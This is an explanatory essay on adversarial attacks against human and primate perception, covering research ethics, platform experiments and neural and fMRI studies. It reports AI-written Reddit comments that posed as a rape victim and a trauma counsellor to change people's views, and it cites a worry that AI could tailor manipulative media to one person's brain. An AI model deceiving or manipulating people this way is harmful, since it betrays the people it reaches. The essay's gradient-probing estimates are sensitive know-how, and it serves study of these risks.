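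Much of ethics review depends on whether a study involves more than "minimal risk", which the Common Rule defines as no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. The current version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, dates from October 2024. It requires informed consent and lets participants withdraw at any time without reprisal.

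An experiment in which adults look at pictures and press buttons might not need full review. The Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" if participants agree in advance and the data meet one of several privacy conditions. The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have lasting ill effects, and the official examples include solving puzzles under noisy conditions. Thirty-four sessions on the same photograph are not brief, so that study would probably go to a review board, even though boredom is not a serious risk.

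Participants may answer differently if they know the study's purpose, such as turning bananas into a crocodile. Under the exemption, researchers may mislead participants about the study only if the participants agreed beforehand to be misled. Otherwise, a board can waive or alter the consent requirements if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must later debrief participants by explaining what they were not told.

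Such rules still allowed Gaziv and colleagues to run an experiment designed to make people misname animals. An ethics board approved the protocol, which involved no more than minimal risk. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing site, and paid them for all their time, including recruitment. They didn't try to collect identifying information, and they let anyone stop at any point.

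Their paper also warns that this knowledge could help malicious actors "subtly and non-consensually disrupt the perception of humans". A board that follows the Common Rule should not count this danger against a study. Its job is to protect the participants, and the possible long-range effects of applying the results, such as attacks on other people, are outside its remit.

Participants' right to stop is a more practical obstacle to running the whole search on one person. If 5% of participants dropped out after each half-hour session, fewer than one in five would complete all 34 sessions. The experimenter would have to start with five or six people to be likely to finish with one.

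No ethics board should let researchers stop participants from quitting before their 34 sessions are over, show perturbed road signs to people driving in traffic, or search for the images that distress someone most. Nor should a board approve brain surgery on healthy volunteers just to get a richer signal than a button press. But the 20,000-answer test of the crocodile conjecture is merely tedious, and nobody seems to have run it. Ethics rules and cost explain why the most invasive and the most subtle searches are missing from the evidence, but not why the moderate ones are missing too.

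### Experiments that nobody agreed to

An attacker doesn't need approval from an ethics review board, and if he runs a website, he can collect users' clicks, scrolling and replies without paying for them.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that Facebook had changed how many emotional posts appeared in the news feeds of nearly 690,000 users, without asking for their specific consent. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words themselves, a drop of about a tenth of a percentage point. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the company later admitted that it had conducted the study in the wrong way. As a private company, however, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule.

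Ethics review failed to stop a study that caused controversy in 2025. A team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments over four months. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers argued that telling users would have made the study unfeasible.

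The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to tell participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university also says the lead researcher had left before the study began.

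A university reply to the forum's moderators called the experiment's risks minimal. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst doubts that it was low-risk, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. She says research without consent can be acceptable if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method would work and the knowledge is worth it. She adds that researchers must tell people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' consent.

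The Reddit experiment was small as a search. The median participant in Guo and colleagues' study answered nearly as many questions as the experiment posted comments. The comments changed the arguments that people read, and perhaps some opinions, but they did not make anyone misread an image.

Companies routinely run much larger experiments. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a page or feature and compares what they do. *Testes e experiências digitais colocam 'mundo real' em risco* (Rahman, 2024) mentions that LinkedIn ran tests on millions of people without their knowledge, which left many of them with fewer chances to connect with employers. Such experiments can also change how people behave. When workers in Rahman's own research discovered that a platform was experimenting on them, some stopped believing that any change was real, and others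 tried to use the platform less.

New York's lawsuit against TikTok, partly made public in October 2026, contains more serious allegations. According to Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*, the company withheld a protection against repetitive distressing videos from about 15 million US users in early 2022. The complaint cites an internal review that linked this decision to one teenager's repeated exposure to harmful videos before he died by suicide. In 2023, TikTok allegedly gave some groups a button for resetting recommendations that didn't work, placed users in such groups more than 63,000 times, and measured how this affected viewing time and advertising revenue.

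TikTok has broadly denied New York's claims. A spokesperson said the company regularly tests new features "like most companies" (*TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, 2026). If the allegations are true, the 2022 experiment posed far more than minimal risk.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research thinks the transparency provisions in Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act could help protect the public from unethical research. But disclosure is a much weaker safeguard than consent, and it does little to stop an attacker who hides what he is doing.

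None of these experiments attacked perception, but their size suggests what a company could do if it tried. Suppose it showed each of 15 million people one altered version of the same photograph and recorded one forced choice from each. With visible noise and the average person's inconsistency, the earlier formula gives a cosine of about 0.98 with the gradient that people share. With random changes of 2 brightness levels, the cosine would be only about 0.01, and an attack would need roughly a hundred times the ideal perturbation budget. Even a platform of that size couldn't find a very fine weakness by random probing, though a good surrogate might help it choose where to look.

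A company could also study one user for years. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) worries that an AI system could use a person's history of online interactions to generate video, audio and text tailored to that person's brain. He worked on the experiments of Elsayed and colleagues, and treats adversarial examples as a hint that such precise control is possible.

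Someone who scrolls past 200 thumbnails a day gives about 73,000 responses a year, close to the 79,000 in the table. These responses would reveal far less about fine patterns than forced choices about one photograph, because the thumbnails are all different and whether people click depends mostly on what a thumbnail shows. The effects that Sohl-Dickstein fears are addiction, outrage and buying whatever brand of soda the system recommends. A platform can measure those effects directly and can cause them with images that everyone sees correctly.

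## Small image changes that redirect single neurons in monkeys

Recording from a monkey's brain gives an experimenter much of the information that attackers of human perception lack. Electrodes measure graded responses inside the visual system several times a second, and the experimenter can fit a surrogate model to those responses and follow its gradient. After six days of this, image changes that people could hardly detect shifted the responses of neurons deep in a monkey's visual system. Slightly larger changes made pictures that normally evoked little response from a neuron activate it as strongly as the pictures it normally responded to most. Nobody tested whether the changes altered what the monkey saw.

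### What an electrode adds

Most of these experiments record from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the primate pathway for recognizing objects. Surgeons implant grids of roughly a hundred fine electrodes there. Each electrode picks up spikes (brief electrical pulses), usually from several neighbouring neurons at once. Researchers call each recording location a site and count its spikes shortly after an image appears.

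For estimating a gradient from random probes, a graded response helps less than one might expect. Suppose that a site's response changes in proportion to $g\cdot u_b+r\,\eta_b$, with the probe $u_b$ and noise ratio $r$ defined as for button presses. The attacker can now weight each probe by the size of the response instead of just its sign, and the number of probes he needs becomes

$$B\approx d\,(1+r^2)\,\frac{\cos^2\theta}{1-\cos^2\theta}.$$

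This is the formula for button presses without the factor of $\pi/2$, so it saves only about a third of the trials.

The bigger advantage of recording from neurons is that the attacker can start from any photograph, because a site's response to it can rise or fall. A button press is informative only near the border between two answers, since a person will call a clear photograph of bananas "bananas" whatever small probe the attacker adds. Recording also collects responses faster. Guo and colleagues showed a new image every fifth of a second and analysed 21 sites, which gave about a hundred responses a second, compared with one button press every three seconds from a person.

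Neurons are no more consistent than people, though. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) accepted a site if its responses to two showings of the same images had a correlation of at least 0.3. In the usual noise model, this correlation equals $1/(1+r^2)$, so $r$ is about 1.5 at the cutoff, close to the human average of 1.35.

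The attacker can also use the recordings to fit an encoding model, which predicts brain responses from the image. If the model contains a neural network, the attacker can differentiate it and use it as a surrogate.

### Steering neurons with no limit on the image

The early experiments did not limit how much the image could change. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network to synthesize images that pushed chosen sites in V4, an area midway along the visual pathway, beyond their naturally occurring activity. They also had some success in controlling the sites of a population independently of one another.

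Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for pictures that made neurons fire strongly, without using a model of the neurons. They used a generative network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. In each round they showed a monkey 40 pictures, kept the ten lists that had produced the most firing, and made thirty new ones by mixing and mutating the more successful lists. An experiment ran for up to 250 rounds, or about 10,000 pictures, and took one to three hours.

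This attack used only queries and the scores they returned, and it worked on a living brain. In 45 of 46 experiments across six monkeys, firing rates in response to the evolving pictures changed reliably, with average rises of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the animal. For one neuron that responded most strongly to the heads and torsos of monkeys, the search repeatedly produced a brown object topped by a smaller round patch with dark spots. Responses to a fixed set of reference pictures, shown throughout, mostly held steady or fell slightly, so adaptation was too weak to disrupt the search.

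The search was easier because it covered 4,096 dimensions instead of 150,528 and because the generative network had learned from real photographs. But the pictures started as random textures and could end up as anything. A picture that strongly excites a neuron is an adversarial example only if it also stays close to an original that doesn't strongly excite it.

### Faces that swayed neurons and people

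Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, limited the image changes and also asked people what they saw. They recorded from two monkeys' face patches, regions of IT whose neurons respond mainly to faces. Their hardest task was to make photographs of human faces register as monkey faces.

Their surrogate was a ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, fitted to 22 neurons' responses to about a thousand ordinary pictures. In the version that worked best on people, they adjusted a human face until the surrogate's predicted responses matched the average pattern for monkey faces. To test whether the changes had worked on the neurons, they trained a classifier on the recorded responses to tell human faces from monkey faces, then ran it on the responses to the altered faces.

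At the largest budget, the classifier classified 19% of these altered human faces as monkey faces. People who could look at them for at least a second called 64% of them monkey faces. Images made to fool an ensemble of 14 networks barely affected either the neurons or the people. In general, the further an altered image shifted the neurons, the more people misnamed it, and the match was about as close as the differences between individual people allowed. This is fairly direct evidence that activity in these neurons and human answers are correlated, although the neurons and the answers came from different species.

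The changes were large, however. Yuan and colleagues measured them by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel in brightness levels, which for their greyscale images gives

$$\|\delta\|_2\approx 0.88\sqrt{\text{MSE}} .$$

Their maximum of 800 is an L2 change of about 25, or 43 if each pixel counts three times, as in a colour image. That is more than enough to paste in part of another face. When they turned monkey faces or patches of noise into human faces, simple blending towards a real human face worked better on people than any method based on neurons.

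Yuan and colleagues also report that networks changed their answers at noise levels over 100 times lower than people did. Because MSE is a squared measure, the gap in L2 is much smaller. People took half the human faces for monkey faces at an MSE of 750, and the networks did so at 2.1, a ratio of about 19 in L2. In the reverse direction, the ratio is about 11. Yuan and colleagues add that even their figure is probably too high, because it is far easier to optimize an image against a network.

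The attack was difficult partly because the surrogate models were inaccurate. Encoding models fitted only to ordinary pictures poorly predicted how neurons would respond to altered ones, and an attacker needs those predictions to choose the alterations.

### Attack, record and refit

Guo and colleagues dealt with this by recording responses to their own attacks and refitting the surrogate to them. Write $R_i(x)$ for the response of site $i$ to image $x$, and $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of its responses over many ordinary photographs. They define the site's sensitivity at a budget of $\epsilon$ as

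$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\big|R_i(x)-R_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big].$$

A sensitivity of 1 means that the worst perturbation changes the response by about as much as the response typically varies between photographs. The same measure works for a unit in a network. Nobody can find the true maximum for a neuron, so any measured value is a lower bound.

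The experiment ran for six days on one monkey:

1. Take a robust ResNet-50 and attach one output for each of the 21 sites, connected at random to begin with.
2. For each site and photograph, run projected gradient descent on this surrogate twice, once to raise the predicted response and once to lower it. Keep the perturbation with the larger predicted effect.
3. Show the original and altered photographs to the monkey in shuffled order, each for a tenth of a second, and count the spikes.
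4. Refit the whole surrogate to the responses, and start again the next day with new photographs.

Sessions lasted about five hours. An original and its altered version appeared 25 minutes apart on average, so adaptation to one photograph is unlikely to explain the results.

Noise could have inflated the measured changes, because the absolute difference between two noisy spike counts is positive even if the perturbation does nothing. Guo and colleagues therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's surrogate had predicted and as negative otherwise, so that the changes average to zero when a perturbation has no effect.

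By the last day, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the layer just before the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of two robust networks trained with an L2 budget of 3. The comparison makes the neurons look less sensitive relative to the networks, because the researchers attacked the networks with exact gradients and took the best of 100 random starts for each unit.

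Neuroscientists often describe an IT neuron by the objects it responds to most. One site in the study responded most strongly to pressure gauges and far less to dogs. Changing a photograph of a dog by 2.5 in L2 was enough to raise the site's response to the level for pressure gauges. The average change needed across sites was slightly over 2.5 according to the paper's main text, but 4.0 according to a figure caption. When changes of up to 10 were allowed, the altered pictures drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the categories that normally drove them most, but the pictures usually didn't look like members of those categories.

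The starting photographs were arbitrary, not borderline cases. All 21 sites became more responsive to perturbation as the budget rose from 1 to 10, and in closer tests of three sites, this held for most starting photographs.

In Guo and colleagues' image-comparison test, people did barely better than guessing when the changes had an L2 budget of 1, which is less than the $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ needed to turn a single pixel from black to white. Somewhat larger changes may be just as hard to notice, since *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reports from pilot data that people did not detect perturbations of 5. But Guo and colleagues didn't ask anyone to name the objects in the altered pictures, which is a different task from noticing a change.

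### What better access was worth

At a budget of 1, the measured effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day, when the surrogate had been trained on 20,000 responses, and the sixth, when it had been trained on 100,000. The surrogate improved while the monkey, the sites and the budget stayed the same. If the team had stopped on the second day, they would have overestimated the neurons' robustness nearly threefold. Gaussian noise of the same size, which an experimenter without a surrogate would typically test, had much less effect than even the second-day attack.

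This is an example of the access argument in a brain. A surrogate whose gradient makes an angle $\theta$ with the target's produces an effect of about $\epsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$, so a 2.7-fold larger effect means a 2.7-fold larger cosine. Because no cosine exceeds 1, the cosine on the second day was at most $1/2.7\approx0.37$. The final cosine is unknown, and each possible value implies a different true sensitivity.

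| Surrogate's cosine on day six | Its cosine on day two | How much less sensitive the sites really are than ordinary units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 5 times |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | Not at all |

These neurons could be as fragile as an ordinary network only if the final surrogate's gradients captured just 1% of the squared length of theirs. That seems low for a model refitted to 100,000 responses, though it can't be ruled out. But if the cosine between the surrogate's gradients and the neurons' is at all below 1, the neurons are more fragile, relative to robust networks, than the published comparison suggests. The recordings therefore fit the moderate version of the access explanation much better than the strong one.

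Some of the 2.7-fold growth may come from the scoring, because a better surrogate also predicts the direction of a change more reliably, which turns some negative scores positive. This makes little difference to an attacker, because pushing a neuron the wrong way is also a failure.

### From fragile neurons to fragile perception

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, found the experiment illuminating but disagreed with the interpretation. Guo and colleagues had described an apparent paradox in which perception seems robust even though the responses of the neurons it depends on are easily changed. Lonnqvist and colleagues reply that this is puzzling only if IT codes object categories sparsely, with only a few neurons representing each one. They assume that the monkey was not fooled, and conclude from the recordings that the code is not sparse and there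 is no paradox.

More generally, they argue correctly that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. An average over a thousand neurons hardly moves if an attacker redirects one of them. But if all thousand shift a little in the same harmful direction, the answer can change, even though no single neuron looks fragile.

How much protection a population gives depends on what its neurons have in common. Suppose that $N$ neurons carry the same evidence and that a later stage of the brain averages them. A sensible attacker would then aim at the average. If each neuron has a gradient of the same length, and the gradients of any two have a cosine of $c$, the gradient of the average is shorter than that of a single neuron by a factor of

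$$\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{N}} .$$

With a thousand neurons whose weaknesses are unrelated ($c=0$), the average is 32 times harder to move than one neuron. That would be a powerful form of the error correction that Guo and colleagues suggest, and it needs no mechanism beyond averaging. But if $c$ is just 0.01, the factor falls to about ten, and adding more neurons hardly helps. At 0.25 the factor is two. Perception could therefore be robust even if it depends on fragile neurons, provided that they are fragile in different ways. The surrogate that Guo and colleagues fitted to 21 sites could provide a first estimate of $c$, although its gradients may be more alike than the neurons' own, because all 21 outputs share one network.

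Lonnqvist and colleagues go further and say that the recordings imply nothing about the robustness of primate perception as a whole. That seems too strong, because in the three networks that Guo and colleagues tested, those with more robust units were also more robust overall. Three networks of similar design are a small sample, and Lonnqvist and colleagues cite work on networks where this link fails, but sensitive neurons should still make us a little less confident that perception is robust.

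Their own argument also assumes that the monkey saw a dog rather than a pressure gauge, which nobody observed. The monkey only had to keep looking at the screen, so it couldn't report what it saw. The assumption is plausible, because the altered pictures generally didn't look to the researchers like the images that activated the neurons most strongly.

### Pushing ten sites in a chosen direction

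If object categories are spread over many neurons, an attacker has to change the activity of many neurons together. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tried to do this with small groups of recording sites. Gaziv and DiCarlo had also worked on the 2023 experiments that used robust networks to make people misname animals. The team ran six two-day experiments in three monkeys. On the first day, they recorded responses to over 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses at about ten sites and used it to design the perturbations. On the second day, they showed the perturbed images to the same monkey.

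They treated the responses of $n$ sites as a point in an $n$-dimensional space and picked a direction $\hat u$ in it, such as "more activity at sites 2, 5 and 7, and no change elsewhere". If $\Delta$ is the change that a perturbation causes, then

$$\text{intended effect}=\Delta\cdot\hat u,\qquad \text{side effect}=\frac{\|\Delta-(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\|_2}{\sqrt{n-1}} .$$

They rescaled the responses so that one unit, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation across ordinary photographs. A site's normal range, from lowest to highest, is about $4\sigma$.

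The typical intended effect was $2.7\sigma$, roughly two-thirds of that range, averaged over four experiments. Each experiment used 50 photographs and ten directions involving several sites. The intended effect was about two and a half times the side effect. The side effects varied between photographs and partly cancelled, so the ratio rose to nearly five when Gaziv and colleagues averaged over photographs first. They could push single sites further. One site that fired between 54 and 294 spikes per second in response to ordinary photographs averaged 514 when they targeted it.

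In another test, they photographed everyday scenes with a phone and showed crops of each scene in quick succession to imitate a viewer's eye movements. They perturbed the crops so that the activity of six sites, plotted one column at a time, would form the MIT logo. The logo was recognizable in the recordings.

The surrogate overestimated how strongly the perturbations would affect the neurons. It predicted average effects of about 4 to $10\sigma$, depending on the direction, although it was usually right about which directions would be easier. Some overprediction is inevitable, because the search favours perturbations whose effects the surrogate overestimates. To find out how much an inaccurate fit contributes, the researchers built an artificial monkey from units of the same network they used as the surrogate. Even with as many training images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended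 to side effects was five times lower than predicted. An attacker with electrodes and the right kind of network therefore still has much less than white-box access, and the neurons may be easier to steer than these results suggest.

Gaziv and colleagues judged the perturbations nearly imperceptible by visual inspection. Their published objective limits the side effects but not the L2 norm of the image change, so the size of the perturbations is hard to compare with the budgets of Guo and colleagues.

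If the perturbed photographs do look the same, large changes in IT can leave perception unchanged. Gaziv and colleagues call this degeneracy, meaning that many states of IT may correspond to one percept. It would support the representation explanation, because later stages would discard the changes an attacker produced in IT. But Gaziv and colleagues chose their directions arbitrarily, while an attacker would choose the direction that matters most for naming the object. They also recorded about ten sites in an area of some ten million neurons, whose activity probably varies along at least a thousand independent dimensions, so we don't know how the perturbations affected the rest of the area.

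### Whether behaviour follows

Gaziv and colleagues leave behavioural tests to future work. The closest later attempt, *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), used electric current instead of altered images. It used a model of IT to choose electrodes and pictures that might shift two monkeys' choices. In one experiment, the monkeys' behaviour correlated with the model's predictions, but the overall shift was not significantly different from zero. In the other, behaviour did shift, but without a clear correlation with the predictions. Deteriorating electrode signals prevented further tests. Even a clean result would have shown only that activity in IT can influence what a monkey chooses, not that a small image change produces enough of the right activity to do so.

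In a rough comparison, people in the 2023 experiments needed larger image changes than the monkey's neurons did. An L2 change of about 4 redirected the average site in Guo and colleagues' monkey, while people needed 9 to choose the attacker's category more than 10% of the time and 30 to choose it about 60% of the time. But nobody had fitted the guide networks to those people. If fitting helped as much as it did between the second and sixth days with the monkey, the 9 would shrink to 3.3 and the 30 to 11. A change of 3.3 would fit within the crocodile conjecture's budget if the attacker spread it almost evenly over the image, but a change of 11 would not. So a better surrogate might explain much of the gap between neurons and people without disproving the conjecture.

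Experiments with a monkey trained to report what it sees could settle more of this than further passive viewing. The experimenter would fit one surrogate model to both the monkey's neurons and its choices, design the perturbations to change the choices, and record both on the same trials. If the neurons' responses changed as predicted but the monkey kept choosing "dog", the error correction would have to happen in the wider population of neurons or further downstream.

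## Designing images for human brain regions from fMRI models

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) lets researchers run a coarse version of the monkey experiments in people, without surgery. They fit an encoding model to people's brain responses, use it to design images for a chosen brain region, and show those images to new people. The images raise activity in the region, though usually no more than well-chosen photographs. They work mostly because they show something the region already responds to strongly, such as a face, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a small change to a photograph could mislead anyone.

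### How brain scans become a model with a gradient

fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity and last for several seconds. The scanner gives one value per voxel, a small block of brain tissue. Much of this work relies on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), whose voxels are 1.8 millimetres wide. According to *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023), eight people each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, two or three times each, over 30 to 40 scanning sessions.

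Building an encoding model from such data takes four steps:

1. Estimate how strongly each voxel responded to each photograph.
2. Run the same photographs through a network that already recognizes objects, and record the activity of its units. These numbers are the features, $\phi(x)$.
3. For each voxel $v$, find weights $w_v$ that predict its response from the features.
4. Test the predictions on photographs left out of the fitting.

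The third step usually uses ridge regression, which penalizes large weights because there may be more features than photographs. It minimizes

$$\sum_i\big(r_{v,i}-w_v\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\|w_v\|^2 ,$$

where $r_{v,i}$ is the voxel's response to photograph $x_i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used about 78,000 features per movie frame. They treat the fitted weights as one more layer on top of the network, which makes the whole model differentiable:

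$$\nabla_x \hat r_v(x)=\sum_j w_{v,j}\,\nabla_x\phi_j(x).$$

To target a region, the experimenter averages the predictions for its voxels and follows the gradient of that average.

The equation also shows a weakness, because the model's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the network's features. Brain data therefore can't restore a pattern that the network doesn't respond to. The regression can learn to give less weight to patterns that people ignore, but only if those patterns vary enough among the photographs. Gu's and Shinkle's teams both used ordinary networks, which are poor predictors of what fools people, whereas the monkey experiments with the smallest image changes used robust networks.

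### What a voxel hides

An NSD voxel contains on the order of a hundred thousand neurons. If the image changes that most affect each neuron were unrelated, the averaging formula from the monkey experiments would make the voxel's response about 300 times harder to change than a single neuron's. The scanner would not detect an image change that altered the responses of only a few neurons, so a model fitted to its output mostly learns the responses that neighbouring neurons share.

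fMRI data are also slow to collect. NSD participants saw one picture every four seconds, while the monkey that Guo and colleagues studied saw five a second. The maximum of 30,000 trials per NSD participant takes 33 hours of viewing.

Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, showed four people just 185 images, at least 20 times each, over about ten hours of scanning per person. They modeled three brain regions, which respond most to faces, places and bodies respectively. The predicted responses had an average correlation of 0.82 with those measured in a person whose data they had left out of the fitting. Professors who study these regions reached 0.77 when they guessed the responses.

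Much of that accuracy comes from telling a face from a house. Among images of the same kind, the correlation was 0.39 for the models and 0.23 for the professors. An attacker's task is even harder, because two versions of one photograph differ far less than photographs of two different faces.

### Predicted and measured responses

Ratan Murty and colleagues used their models to search almost 3.5 million photographs for any that might excite a region more than its preferred category does. The 5,000 highest-ranked images for the face region all contained faces, and the results for the other two regions were equally clear. Images synthesized with a generative network also looked like the expected category. The team had planned to scan people viewing any exceptions but found none, so these results are only the models' predictions.

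A search limited to photographs and realistic synthetic images could easily miss a strange pattern that excites the face region. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* gives some reason to think such patterns exist. In that study, networks optimized to reproduce a region's brain responses mostly kept its preference even when their training images never included the preferred category. The proposed explanation is that these regions respond to general structure that other images may share.

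Several other teams did scan people. Gu and colleagues used NeuroGen, which couples an encoding model to a generative network. They averaged the models of the eight NSD participants and designed images for a face, a body and a word region. Six new people viewed these images, along with the photographs that the model ranked highest and images predicted to evoke an average response. They then built a personal model for each of the six people, using about 2% as much data as NSD has per person, and scanned them again.

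Shinkle and Lescroart started from random noise and adjusted the image itself for 2,500 steps, without a generative network. Images optimized for face regions still had recognizable eyes and mouths, and images optimized for place regions still had scene-like content.

BrainDiVE, introduced in *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023), uses an encoding model's gradient to steer a diffusion model as it produces an image. The 2023 study did not include scans of people viewing the generated images. Henderson, Luo and colleagues later ran those scans in *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex*.

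In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) searched the space of a vision-language model, where a list of numbers summarizes each picture's content. They targeted the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. They started from 65 photographs with a predicted response near zero and made two versions of each, one to raise amygdala activity and one to lower it.

| Method | People scanned | What the scanner measured |
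|---|---|---|
| NeuroGen, shared model | 6 | In all three target regions, higher responses than to "average" images, but no higher than to the best photographs |
| NeuroGen, personal models | The same 6 | No significant gain in the target region over images made for the group or for other people |
| Direct pixel optimization | 2 | In each person, four of five regions responded most to their own images; significant in three regions for one person and one for the other |
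| Direct pixel optimization, models of other people | 4 | A significant advantage in three of five regions |
| NeuroVolve | 6 | Amygdala activity rose as intended but did not fall significantly; no advantage over the best photographs |
| BrainDiVE | 12 | Greater category selectivity than with natural images |

Only the BrainDiVE test shows designed images clearly activating their target regions more strongly than natural images do. In monkeys, by contrast, designed images could push a site well beyond its highest response to ordinary photographs. Voxel averaging and the choice of regions may each explain some of the difference. A face region, for example, probably responds about as strongly to a good photograph of a face as to any other image, which leaves little room for improvement.

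NeuroGen worked better in people whose responses the shared model predicted more accurately. Differences in signal quality could explain this, because Gu and colleagues measured prediction accuracy and NeuroGen's success on the same scans. Someone with a cleaner signal would score higher on both even if the model fitted everyone's brain equally well. The result therefore doesn't clearly support the access argument, which predicts that a closer surrogate gives more control.

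Personal models would matter most to an attacker looking for weaknesses specific to one person. They made no difference in the targeted face region, but three later face regions responded more to images made for that person than to images made for others. NeuroVolve's designed images also differ between people. Pairs of NSD participants whose face regions responded most to similar photographs tended to get similar designed images (a correlation of 0.80), but the study did not test these personal differences in a scanner.

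None of these methods had to preserve an original picture. The images NeuroVolve made to raise amygdala activity mostly ended up as smiling or open-mouthed faces, whatever the starting photograph showed. *BrainACTIV* (García Cerdas, Sartzetaki and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the form of an attack, because it edits a given photograph to raise or lower a region's activity while keeping the photograph's structure. But its edits bring out the category the region responds to most, so they change what the photograph shows.

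### Newer encoders and faster loops

Recent encoding models often replace linear regression with a more flexible method. *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* divides the brain into 1,000 regions, each of which can use different image features, and predicts NSD responses significantly better than a linear mapping. *MindSimulator* (2025) also reports an improvement over linear regression. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) uses a new encoder in BrainDiVE and produces images of the expected categories, ranked by predicted response. *StimFlow* (Bui, Dang and colleagues, 2026) generates a different response on each run to imitate how a person's responses vary between trials.

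A model that predicts brain responses to photographs more accurately doesn't necessarily provide a better gradient. A comparison of 126 encoding models, presented in Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026), found that they did not predict responses to synthetic images or video. Models fitted to large, varied datasets such as NSD generalized best. Gu and colleagues saw no significant loss of accuracy on their own synthetic images, but they had set their generator to stay close to realistic photographs. An adversarial perturbation moves an image away from the photographs a model was fitted to, and Yuan and colleagues had already found that encoding models of monkey neurons predict poorly on images unlike their training photographs.

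Modeling a particular person's brain is becoming easier. Another abstract from the same Vision Sciences Society session describes a model that infers how a new person's voxels respond from a few examples, without retraining. A third presents a public library of ready-made encoding models. An attacker may soon need only a short scan of the target, or none if a model of someone else is good enough.

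Optimizing stimuli during a scan is harder than designing them between scans. *The Automatic Neuroscientist* describes a system that used fMRI responses as they arrived to choose each new stimulus. The system found roughly the intended combination of sights and sounds in all five participants, but it searched only a two-dimensional grid. Gu and colleagues considered live optimization of images too difficult and designed theirs between scans.

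Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity at the scalp within milliseconds, so it avoids the slow blood signal that fMRI relies on, but it localizes activity poorly. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses EEG to guide image generation without a gradient from the brain. It scores each image by how closely the EEG response matches a target, fits a simple statistical model to the scores, and follows that model's gradient.

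A separate test only searched for a target among 600 existing images, without generating new ones. It used a network trained to predict EEG in place of a brain, so it shows only that the search works on a surrogate. The best network's predictions correlated at 0.34 with real recordings, and the researchers estimated that a perfect model would reach at least 0.39. Nine different networks mostly scored within a percentage point or two of one another, so noise in the recordings seems to be a bigger obstacle than the choice of network. Li, Xie and colleagues also report two tests with real participants, one guided by EEG and the other by people's ratings of their own emotions. Neither task involved a small change to a fixed photograph.

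### What an attacker gains

Like electrodes, a scanner could let an attacker estimate a gradient at the clean photograph, because the activity of a brain region may change slightly even when a probe is too small to change the person's answer.

Suppose he adds random mixtures of 1,024 coarse patterns to one photograph and records a region's response. Assume that repeated measurements of that response have a correlation of 0.3, the cutoff that Gaziv and colleagues used for monkey recordings. The formula for graded responses then gives

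$$B\approx 1{,}024\times\frac{1}{0.3}\times\frac{0.25}{0.75}\approx 1{,}140$$

trials for a cosine of 0.5 within those patterns. At four seconds each, that is 76 minutes in the scanner.

This estimate is too optimistic for small probes, because the correlation of 0.3 describes responses to different photographs. If the probes changed the response only a tenth as much as switching photographs does, the attacker would need about 80,000 trials, which would take 89 hours. That is nearly three times as many trials as any NSD participant completed.

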